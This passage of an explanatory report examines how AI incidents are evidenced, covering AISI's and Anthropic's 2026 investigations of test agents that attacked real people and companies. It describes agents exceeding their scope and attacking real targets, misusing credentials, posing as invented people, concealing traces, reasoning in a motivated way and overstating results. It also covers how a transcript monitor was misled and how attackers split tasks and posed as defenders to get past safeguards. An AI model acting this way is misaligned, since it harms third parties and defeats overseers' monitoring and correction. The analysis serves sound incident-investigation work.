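If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, that range would overlap the official 5–20% by 10 points, and the two together would span 19 points, giving an agreement score of 53%. Mandel and Irwin (2021) objected in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* that this method lowers the scores of readers who give precise answers. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% falls entirely within the official 55–80%, yet scores only 60%. They rescored the answers by the share of each reader's range that fell inside the official one.

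| What readers saw | Original score | Mandel and Irwin's score |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 60% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Mandel and Irwin's measure seems fairer, since an analyst who writes "likely" doesn't mean that every value from 55% to 80% is equally plausible. But the choice of measure hardly changes the practical conclusion. Only 47% of those offered the link opened the table, so many readers will miss a glossary at the end of a report. The brackets work partly because they put the answer next to the question, and a report should use them for that reason. The volunteers had signed up to hear about a research project and more than half were Australian, so the exact percentages may not apply to newspaper readers.

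Experts disagree about these words too. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. Official scales also differ. "Likely" means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the UN's climate panel and 60–90% at NATO, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. An 85% chance is "likely" on all three scales but "very likely" in ICD 203. Averages can hide such disagreements. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which pools older studies, reports average readings of 85% for "very likely" and 68% for "probable", both within ICD 203's ranges.

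A chatbot's summary could make a report's claims sound more certain than they are. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a finding that language models give the same expression of uncertainty a higher probability when they already rate the statement it describes as true. A model that already rates "criminals use AI" as true could therefore overstate a cautious report of such use.

A numerical range alone may not make readers see a statistic as uncertain. In one experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, readers rated the uncertainty of a statistic about the present at 3.70 on average when it came with a numerical range, 3.72 when it came with no warning, and 4.54 when it came with a warning in words. In an earlier experiment, in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, readers noticed both kinds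 of warning. Since the results conflict, a report should give both the words and the range.

### Known, estimated or unknown

Most incident reports are mostly dates, names and totals, and a seven-level probability scale would be excessive for these. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) propose more simply that whoever files a first report should mark their entries as known, estimated or unknown. This is meant to let people report early without pretending to know everything. Later reports can fill the gaps under the same incident number.

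Their template has these boxes for six entries: the start, detection and end dates, the number of users affected, the number of other people affected, and the economic damage. It also separates fact from cause, much as accident investigators do. In one field, the reporter describes "observable system behaviour" and is told to avoid causal explanations. Suspected causes go in a later section, where "unknown" is one of the choices.

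The rule should go further than the template. The model's name and version are required entries but have no such boxes, although a user of a shop's chatbot will rarely know either. A reporter who has to fill in the field may guess, and readers will later take the guess for a fact. An entry marked "known" also needs a source, because a company may have logs showing that an incident began at 09:12, while a user may be relying on memory. An entry marked "estimated" needs a method, because an estimate of 400 affected users could be based on a sample of conversations or could be a guess.

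### A claim table for one screenshot

For claims about what happened, a report needs more detail than three boxes can give. Suppose a woman posts a screenshot in which an online shop's chatbot tells her to drop her refund claim or it will publish her home address. A reporter saves the post and interviews her. The shop confirms by email that she used its support chat that evening, but doesn't release the conversation. The reporter's table might look like this:

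| Claim | Evidence | Status | Rival explanation | What would change the status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The posted image contains a threat under the shop's name | The saved post, with a hash and timestamp | Observed | None, though the image itself may be a fake | Proof that the saved copy differs from the post |
| The customer used the support chat that evening | The shop's email | Reported by the shop | The shop looked up the wrong customer | The shop's log, or an automatic email from the chat service |
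| The chat displayed this threat | The screenshot and the customer's account | Reported by the customer | She edited the page before taking the screenshot | The log, or the same conversation reopened in front of a witness |
| An AI model wrote the threat | The shop's website says a chatbot answers all first messages | Inferred | An employee had taken over the chat | A log that identifies the sender of each message |
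| The customer had not asked for a threat | None; the screenshot starts in the middle of the conversation | Unknown | She asked the chatbot to play a villain | The complete transcript |
| The chatbot could see her address | None; the threat doesn't quote the address | Unknown | The model made an empty threat | The chatbot's permissions and the data it received |
| The chatbot wanted to save the shop money | None besides the wording of the threat | Unknown | It followed an instruction, or continued a role-play | The system prompt, the transcript and controlled reruns |

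The first and third claims are easy to confuse. The reporter has observed only an image of the conversation, so "the chatbot threatened her" can't be labelled "observed", however clear the image is. The fourth claim is an inference because it assumes that nobody at the shop had taken over from the chatbot by then. If someone had, the threat may be just as serious, but it is not an AI incident.

Separate rows also prevent the common mistake of calling a whole sequence of events likely because each step is likely. Suppose the reporter thinks there is a 70% chance that the chat displayed the threat, a 70% chance that, if it did, a model wrote the threat, and a 70% chance that, if both are true, the customer hadn't asked for it. Each step is "likely" in ICD 203's terms, but the chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, which is "unlikely".

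A week later, the shop lets the reporter inspect the log. It lists the chatbot as the sender and includes the whole conversation, in which the customer never mentions a role-play. The reporter can now mark the third, fourth and fifth claims as observed in the log, with a note that the shop supplied it. She should keep the old statuses and their dates in the table so that readers can see what she knew when she first published. The last claim remains unknown, because the log doesn't establish why the chatbot wrote what it did.

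### False precision and lost caveats

One objection to such labels is that they make weak claims look scientific. NIU reports that critics say this of confidence levels, arguing that a statistical tool doesn't belong in this kind of analysis. Wintle and colleagues describe a similar objection to numbers in a Canadian intelligence unit that wrote probabilities such as "1/10" beside its judgments from 2004 to 2011. Its members resisted at first because readers might think somebody had calculated the figures. They got used to it, and the unit's head reported that the numbers made people more attentive to the judgments.

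The objection holds for numbers without a basis. The reporter can use her 70% figures to test her own reasoning, but she shouldn't print them as findings, because her evidence can't distinguish 70% from 60%. The objection is much weaker against the four statuses, which don't imply any precision. Leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the problem, since a reader who sees "likely" will still supply a number, possibly a very different one.

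The other objection is that caveats get lost in headlines. The PromptLock case supports this objection. ESET's press release had "first AI-powered ransomware" at the top and "proof of concept" in its fifth bullet point, and at least one news site then attributed to ESET a judgment that was not in ESET's post. Even readers who see a caveat may not understand it. In the randomized trials in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, a plain statement about how certain the evidence was helped people, but most of them still misjudged how sure they could be.

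The best remedy is to put a claim's status in the claim itself, where an editor can't cut it without rewriting the sentence. "Customer says shop's chatbot threatened her" is barely longer than "Shop's chatbot threatens customer", and "says" serves the same purpose as "alleged" in the AI Incident Database's definition of an incident. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents called PromptLock a "prototype" in the title of its entry, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025). SecurityWeek put the correction in the first sentence of its later story, so even readers who stopped there learned that PromptLock came from academics.

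Some editors will still drop the qualifying word. But ESET published its caveats with its findings, so anyone can compare iTnews' version with the original and see where the reference to malicious actors was added.

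## What can a transcript show about why a model acted as it did?

Even with the complete log, the reporter in the shop case could not say why the chatbot threatened its customer. Investigators of AI agents often also have the chain of thought, which can look like a direct account of the model's reasons. In the summer of 2026, the UK institute AISI and Anthropic both had to explain why models under test had attacked real people or companies. Anthropic published an explanation based largely on what its models had written, and withdrew it six weeks later.

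### The AISI incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. It later used automated scans and expert reading to identify the full set of 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in ten of the 122 runs.

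Most of the actions were part of a single effort by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and a suspicious member of the public opened the code only in an isolated environment. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six providers of domain-name and tunneling services, which can make a program on a private machine reachable from the internet, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

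When somebody publicly challenged the code change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so an investigator who had only the GitHub pages might have seen the edited version. AISI and GitHub later removed what the agent had left behind, which protected other users but made outsiders more dependent on AISI's transcripts.

AISI called the behavior "possible, sustained, and new". The transcripts directly support "possible" and "sustained". "New" is a claim about everything AISI had seen before, and in August AISI was still auditing its past evaluations for similar cases.

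AISI's wording about harm became firmer over time. In August, AISI wrote that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm", and the technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, included the qualifier "to the best of our knowledge". By October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) stated that "no real-world harm was caused". The October claim is stronger and needs more evidence, such as replies from everyone the agent contacted. A maintainer who had to deal with several invented people might also dispute it.

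In its August post, AISI could not say how likely such behavior is elsewhere, or to what extent the agent took the situation for a fictional test. Yet in the same post it stated as fact that the agent "took these actions to complete the task", which is a plausible inference about the agent's reason. AISI did have evidence that the faulty task prompt in some runs can't be the whole cause, because the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

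News coverage grouped the incident with others from the same summer. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the failures were different. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. This difference affects what a transcript can prove, because a model that was told in its prompt that it had no internet access could more reasonably mistake a real website for a fake one.

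### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas" in its reasoning, which suggested an innocent explanation in which the model mistook real people for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

When an agent's transcript outgrows the context window, the software has the model summarize its work so far, and the agent continues from this "compaction summary". Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the agent was on the real internet. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16. Each continuation lasted up to 50 turns, and another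 AI system simulated the tools' responses so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the model directly whether continuing would harm a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also contained a section with the words DO NOT ATTACK, the model continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%, Wilson interval 4% to 30%).

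If the mistake about the maintainer had caused the attack, correcting it should have reduced the attacks. The correction changed the models' answers but not their behavior, which is strong evidence that the mistake wasn't the cause, at least in these replays. The result depends partly on the question, however. Six of seven models showed a gap between their answers and their behavior when Järviniemi and colleagues asked about harm, but the gap was clear in only three when they asked just whether the maintainer was real. Runs also counted as "continuing the attack" if the model only prepared for it, so not all of them ended in an attempt.

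The replays also differ from the incident in a way that favors the model, because Järviniemi and colleagues replaced words such as "persona" and "sim" in the original summary with neutral ones. In July, the mistaken labels were in the agent's own notes, and each later stretch of work started from them.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of argument that the models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated and that the researchers judged clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project that gives instructions to an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such a file. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a synthetic environment, though the date was correct. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 made such errors more often than less capable Anthropic models. Järviniemi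 and colleagues took both findings as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to finish a task shapes the conclusion.

One-sided errors could also come from habit. A model that has spent most of its training in simulations may assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure, whether or not this helps with the task. A good way to distinguish habit from motive would be to give the model a task it could finish only if the target were real. If it still argued that the target was simulated, habit would be the better explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues describe no such test, but they do report that Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, without new evidence to justify it. This fits motive somewhat better than habit.

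On the same day, 23 October, Anthropic published its own study of the nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In August, it had told Axios that the incident showed the need to discuss how to evaluate agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). In the October study, it wrote that the actions "impacted real people and organizations". AISI wrote on the same day that the incident had caused no real-world harm. Both statements can be true only if none of that impact counts as harm. The two October reports are not fully independent, because the teams worked closely together and discussed their findings.

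### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four occurred in hacking exercises by the same outside partner. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open.

The most serious case also involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in the public index from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic thinks all of them belonged to security companies checking new packages. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name, downloaded data on the company's users and deleted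 an account. An internal research model broke into a stranger's system after its assigned target had shut down. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into a third party's machine after trying and failing to abort its task.

The July report described the three incidents then known as closer to operational failures. It suggested that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation, since Claude regularly called the internet a simulation in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic said it regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. By then it had found considerable evidence that the reasoning was biased.

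The withdrawal is a good example for other companies because it includes the old claim, the evidence for it and an explanation of why that evidence was insufficient. The next day, Anthropic also added a note correcting two smaller errors, about how long the package stayed online and how many systems the research model had entered.

To replace the July explanation, Anthropic used four methods and stated the limits of each.

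### Reading the chain of thought

Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions, and Anthropic's main method was to read what the model wrote before each one. At action 81, the model wrote that a defense against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it wrote that attacking the real package index would not be acceptable, and then concluded that it was probably in a simulation.

To measure this tendency, Anthropic showed each tool output separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as real. In the original chain of thought, the model clearly treated the output as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address whether it was real in 27%.

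The contrast shows that the model could recognize such signs, but the gap between 79% and 1% overstates its bias. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model was working on something else. They also lacked the prompt that falsely said there was no internet access, which even an unbiased reader would have given some weight. Anthropic made a fairer comparison for the research model, using only the stretch in which the model was debating whether the internet was real. The figures there were 66% and 31%.

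Anthropic says that models don't always write down everything that affects their actions. A transcript can therefore show that a consideration came up, as at action 81, but the absence of any mention of harm doesn't prove that the model didn't represent it internally. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can at least read it themselves and dispute the labels.

### Asking follow-up questions

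In the second method, Anthropic cut the transcript off at a chosen point, inserted a question from a human, and collected the model's answers. When asked whether its actions might affect real systems, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88% of answers shortly after it committed to its plan. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package.

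The figure then jumped to about 40% after the software compacted the transcript a second time. Compaction only shortens the record, so the jump suggests that the answers depended heavily on how the context presented earlier events. The answers are therefore poor evidence that the model held one stable belief throughout.

Anthropic also varied how it framed the question. When it described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic suggests that the model holds back such concerns when it communicates with people. But the offer of secrecy could itself produce more admissions by implying that there is something to confess. Asking the same kind of private question about something known to be harmless would help distinguish these explanations. The model was also slightly less likely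 to admit harm just after dangerous actions (13%) than after others (17%), but this difference is too small to support a strong conclusion.

Anthropic names the wording of the question as the most significant limit. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorization to access the real company's system, the model said yes in 75% of cases. When Anthropic then asked who exactly had granted this authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. The second answer is true, but the question strongly suggested it. The research model's admissions of bias have the same weakness, because the question began by describing how the model's reasoning had been one-sided.

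Contradictions between a model's answers are more useful, because at least one of the answers must be wrong, whatever the model's internal state. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model took back the admission and insisted that everything was certainly simulated. In 7%, it stopped or reduced what it was doing.

### Editing the transcript and running it again

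Resampling is the best of the four methods for finding causes because it changes one thing and measures what the model does. If a stated reason causes an action, removing the reason should make the model take that action less often.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | Reasoning that called the target possibly real rose from about 11% to 88%; harmful actions stayed near 45% |
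| Mythos 5 | One line stating that the host was live on the public internet | No uploads by the original route; 22% of runs looked for a simulated route instead |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing an established business | Contact with the real company's site stayed about the same, 67% against 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner saying that access was not permitted | Contact fell to about 23%, nearly all of it reading only |
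| Research model | The real company's name replaced by a fictional one | Runs in which it backed off fell from 5.5% to 0% |

Opus 4.7's results are the easiest to interpret. Evidence that the attack was unauthorized made a large difference, while evidence that the company was real made none. This fits the model's reasoning, which acknowledged that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. The better explanation for this incident is therefore that the model acted as though it had permission, not that it thought the target was fake.

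The research model's 5.5% also means that the good ending of its original transcript was probably lucky. In that transcript, the model recognized a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped, which looks like good judgment. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it usually carried on. It might have stopped after more actions, though Anthropic was unsure how likely this was.

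Mythos 5 seems to have behaved differently in the two investigations. One unambiguous line stopped the uploads in Anthropic's test, but 16 additions did not stop the attacks in AISI's. Another Anthropic experiment suggests a possible reason. The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing in the context, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. AISI put its additions in a summary and then let the model work for up to 50 turns, so their effect may have worn off. The incidents and the wording also differed, and neither team tested this explanation across both cases.

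Resampling also has limits. The edits can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and a Claude model invented the tools' responses in the longer reruns. The model also starts in the middle of a transcript that already contains bad behavior, so it may simply continue the pattern.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability tools examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. One of Anthropic's tools, the natural language autoencoder, describes in writing what a set of activations seems to represent. Another, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word.

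Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly referred to a simulation at 234 actions. At 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. The template lens found signs of words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences that did not. Anthropic considers these results only weak evidence of hidden doubt, and inconclusive on their own.

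That caution is right, because the autoencoder can produce false descriptions and the 19% has no comparison figure to show how often the same signal appears by chance. In 4% of the model's reassuring answers to follow-up questions, the tool described something like rationalization, for instance "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing a justification at the time, so the description may just summarize the text, as Anthropic points out.

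Anthropic made a much stronger claim in an earlier assessment of Mythos 5. Before the incidents, it wrote that interpretability analyses of the model's occasional reckless actions "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". After the incidents, the company studied a long transcript and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning. The two statements concern different behavior and don't strictly contradict each other, but anyone who quotes the earlier one should also state the limits of the interpretability tools.

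### AI systems as graders

AI systems did most of the labeling behind these percentages. Anthropic's staff designed the graders and read flagged outputs, but could not check every label. They are most confident in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually distort both sides in the same way. This reasoning applies to the comparison of 13% with 27%. It applies less to the comparison of 79% with 1%, because the 79% comes from fresh copies of Mythos 5 judging the separate outputs, while the 1% describes remarks in the original reasoning.

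Anthropic also says it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But both depend on the model reporting its reasons accurately, and the incidents put that in doubt. Anthropic's resampling results therefore deserve more weight on questions of cause.

In AISI's study, Järviniemi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to classify all the responses, including its own and those of other Anthropic models. This doesn't mean the results are wrong, but adding a grader from a different company would have been a useful check.

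Model-written reasoning can also mislead a model that reads it. A monitor that Anthropic tested for reviewing transcripts after the fact flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident. The reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated, much the same mistake as in the July report. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's turns, the tool calls and their results, the rate rose to about 50%. Investigators should therefore have a person or system judge the actions without seeing the model's explanation.

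### How much did the search cover?

The July report followed a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts from hacking exercises in which Anthropic believed Claude might have reached the internet. An AI agent had searched for the relevant transcripts but missed a set of them. Anthropic found the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside research group. It contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January. The error was in selecting which transcripts to scan, so reading the 141,000 more carefully could not have corrected it.

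Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others "of similar or worse severity".

This is much better evidence than the July scan, but it could still omit an incident if the transcript was not in the collection, the first stage detected no sign of internet access, or Claude misjudged the incident. It also excludes milder incidents.

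Finding the four known incidents is also a weak test of the scan. A scan with a 47% chance of catching each incident independently would still catch all four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so four successes can't rule out a scan that misses half of all incidents. These four may also have been easier to find than the rest, since they were already known. A better test would be to hide a few hundred invented incidents of varying subtlety among the transcripts and report how many the scan finds.

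AISI's statement that there was "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios" needs the same kind of detail. AISI holds records of its own tests, so its view of what customers' agents do is limited. A report that claims to find no other cases should state which records it searched, which it could not search, how the search worked, and how often the search finds deliberately planted cases.

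### Anecdotes and mental language

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) warned about this kind of research a year before the incidents. They compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In one famous anecdote, the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or named the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied films of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of his signs followed prompts from his teachers.

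Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in research on scheming. Much of it relied on striking anecdotes, many studies lacked proper controls or a clear theory, and writers described the results in mental terms that the evidence didn't justify. Several of these critics worked at AISI, so its 2026 investigation is a fair test of whether their advice can be followed.

The complaint about anecdotes doesn't undermine AISI's claim that the behavior was possible, because one well-documented event is enough to show that. A safety institute shouldn't wait for a hundred attacks on real people before reporting the first. Investigators do need numbers and controls to show how common the behavior is or what caused it.

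The 2026 investigations largely put their transcripts in context by reporting how often the behavior occurred, comparing conditions, and explaining how quotations were chosen. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises several times each. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four in 1% or fewer. Anthropic ran a comparable test with a broader definition of severe harm, and found such harm in 82% of Mythos 5's runs and about 30% of runs by two newer models. Both teams also compared real-looking evidence with fake-looking or unedited evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues said they cherry-picked some quotations for clarity and chose others at random.

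As in the ape research, the subject of a simulation may respond to the setting. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the correct statement that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% may therefore reveal little about its behavior on the real internet, despite the firm title of UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The newer Claude models often raised the possibility that their alignment (whether they act as intended) was being tested, while Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had improved or had recognized the test.

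The causes remain uncertain too. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the behavior comes from training that rewards finishing a task regardless of the reasoning, but they had no access to the training records. Anthropic had those records and found no single root cause. It also found that a version of Mythos 5 trained on more exercises about respecting limits scored lower for biased reasoning, averaging 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This shows that training can change the behavior, but it doesn't show what caused it.

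Both reports were more careful than the press about attributing mental states to models. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, concluded that AI agents can now act as "architects of deception". Järviniemi and colleagues put "motivated reasoning" in quotation marks, defined it by the conclusions the model reached, and admitted that the motive was hard to analyze. Anthropic asked what it would mean for a model to hold a belief, and reported that its researchers sometimes disagreed.

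Mental terms can be useful shorthand, but only when a model's words and actions agree. Saying that a model "believes" it is in a simulation may just mean that it will talk and act accordingly in many situations. Mythos 5 could answer that an attack would harm a real person and then continue the attack from the same summary, so either "it knew" or "it didn't know" would leave out part of the result. A report should describe the answers and the actions separately.

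Anthropic could have written something like this in July without delaying its disclosure: "In its reasoning, Claude regularly called the internet a simulation. We have not yet tested whether its actions depended on this."

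## What proof should a company give when it says its model was misused?

AISI and Anthropic had complete transcripts because they were running the agents in their own tests. When a stranger misuses a model, different organizations hold different parts of the evidence. The provider has the prompts, the answers and the account details. The victim has the traces of the attack, and a social network has the posts and the accounts that published them.

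A provider can confirm by itself that a user asked its model to look for weaknesses in a bank's network, but it often can't tell whether the attack succeeded. An agent's transcript includes the results of its commands, but those results may come from a practice copy of the bank's system, and the model may describe them wrongly. The bank can confirm that somebody broke in, just as a social network can count the views of a fake news story, but the bank can't tell whether a model wrote the commands that reached its servers.

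### What Anthropic published about GTG-1002

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to run most of a spying campaign. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. They also built software that split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless by themselves. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days banning accounts and notifying affected organizations.

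| Claim | Evidence in the report | What outsiders would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The group targeted roughly 30 organizations | The types of organization, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies | Names, or statements from some of the targets |
| A "handful" of intrusions succeeded | Anthropic's statement that its investigation validated them | The number, and how Anthropic validated them |
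| AI did 80–90% of the tactical work | Thousands of requests at peak times, several per second, and two example timelines | A definition of "work", and the calculation |
| The group was Chinese and state-sponsored | None | Links to known groups, infrastructure or people |

The Stack, a technology news site, quoted Anthropic as having "high confidence" in the attribution to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The full report presents the attribution as fact.

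Anthropic did not explain what it counted when it put Claude's share of the work at 80–90%. In one of its example timelines, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Claude's share was therefore 86–99% of the time and 14 of the 16 steps listed, or 87.5%. Neither count includes building the framework, and including it would have lowered Claude's share. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building the framework the hardest part and said it took a lot of human work, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

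Anthropic also wrote that the pace of the operation "proves" the use of an autonomous model. Several requests per second rule out a person typing each one, but they don't show whether Claude or the framework determined the next step. By Anthropic's account, the framework controlled the move from one phase of the attack to another.

Anthropic admitted that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work. Because Claude's own reports of success were unreliable, it matters more that Anthropic didn't explain how it validated the intrusions. CyberScoop reported that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organizations, but those were the targets, and far fewer were confirmed victims.

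### The missing indicators

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticized the MIT Sloan paper, objected that Anthropic's report contained no *indicators of compromise*. These are technical traces of an intrusion, such as the hash of a malicious file or the address of a server the attackers used. They help outsiders defend themselves and check the report. For example, a hospital that finds a listed server address in its own network logs has a reason to investigate, as well as evidence about the campaign that doesn't come from Anthropic.

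A security specialist who writes as djnn, quoted by The Stack, said such reports usually also include the attackers' tools, any phishing emails, and advice on how to detect the attack. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but asked for prompts, code samples and failures. Without them, she wrote, nobody could tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done.

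Easterly's objection is more damaging to Anthropic's main claim. Indicators could confirm that somebody attacked the hospital, but they wouldn't show that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Transcript excerpts, with a count of how often humans intervened, would be much better evidence of Claude's share.

Beaumont also complained that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic agrees that the group relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools. But it claimed that AI did the work, which can be true of an attack with no new techniques. Common tools also partly explain the missing indicators, because the hash of a popular network scanner would turn up in many legitimate security tests. They don't explain why Anthropic left out the addresses of the attackers' servers.

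Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organizations with which it has agreements. That reasonably answers the complaint that defenders got no help, at least for those partners, but it doesn't help readers judge whether the report is right. A public statement from even one partner that it had found matching traces would have helped a great deal.

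Klein also gave CyberScoop some of the evidence for the attribution, though he said he couldn't disclose everything. The group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday.

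The working hours and the holiday are evidence about where the operators lived, but not about whether they worked for the government, since a private contractor in China would keep the same calendar. The infrastructure overlap could be much stronger evidence if other researchers could examine it. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that a Chinese state group would choose a closely watched American model, and suggested that the attackers wanted to be noticed.

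### Later evidence

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) called the November case "a suspected state-sponsored campaign". Anthropic did not explain why this wording is weaker than the original. The company may have become less sure, or just adopted a more cautious style. The same report describes many China-based users who worked to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions, which makes the choice of an American model seem less odd than Saade thought.

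Anthropic also wrote that every class of attacker it had investigated now worked in the way it had described in November. This makes the earlier account more plausible, but it comes from the same company. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, provides outside evidence for the general method. It describes a suspected Chinese group that used two agent-based hacking tools against a Japanese technology firm. It doesn't confirm the GTG-1002 campaign, which would require a victim, a government or a security company to find the same intrusions in its own records.

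### What outsiders can check in the September 2026 report

Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking to weapons development. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they don't indicate how common misuse is. What outsiders can check varies greatly from case to case.

| Case | What outsiders can check | What depends on Anthropic's records |
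|---|---|---|
| Fake dating apps (GTG-15001) | Domains, a network address, two app packages and ten brand names | More than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people |
| Russian espionage (GTG-20006) | The names of the malware, and a Microsoft report on the same method of attack through hotel Wi-Fi | AI agents rebuilt the malware when security software detected it |
| Fake news sites run from France (GTG-54002) | A sample of about 70 sites, their paired X accounts and their publication times | Claude wrote or rewrote the articles |
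| Russian state media (GTG-24015) | The published posts and articles | Their text matches what Claude wrote |
| Guided rockets in Yemen (GTG-87001) | Very little | The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
| Biological research (five cases) | Almost nothing | The research, the institutions and the help that Claude gave |

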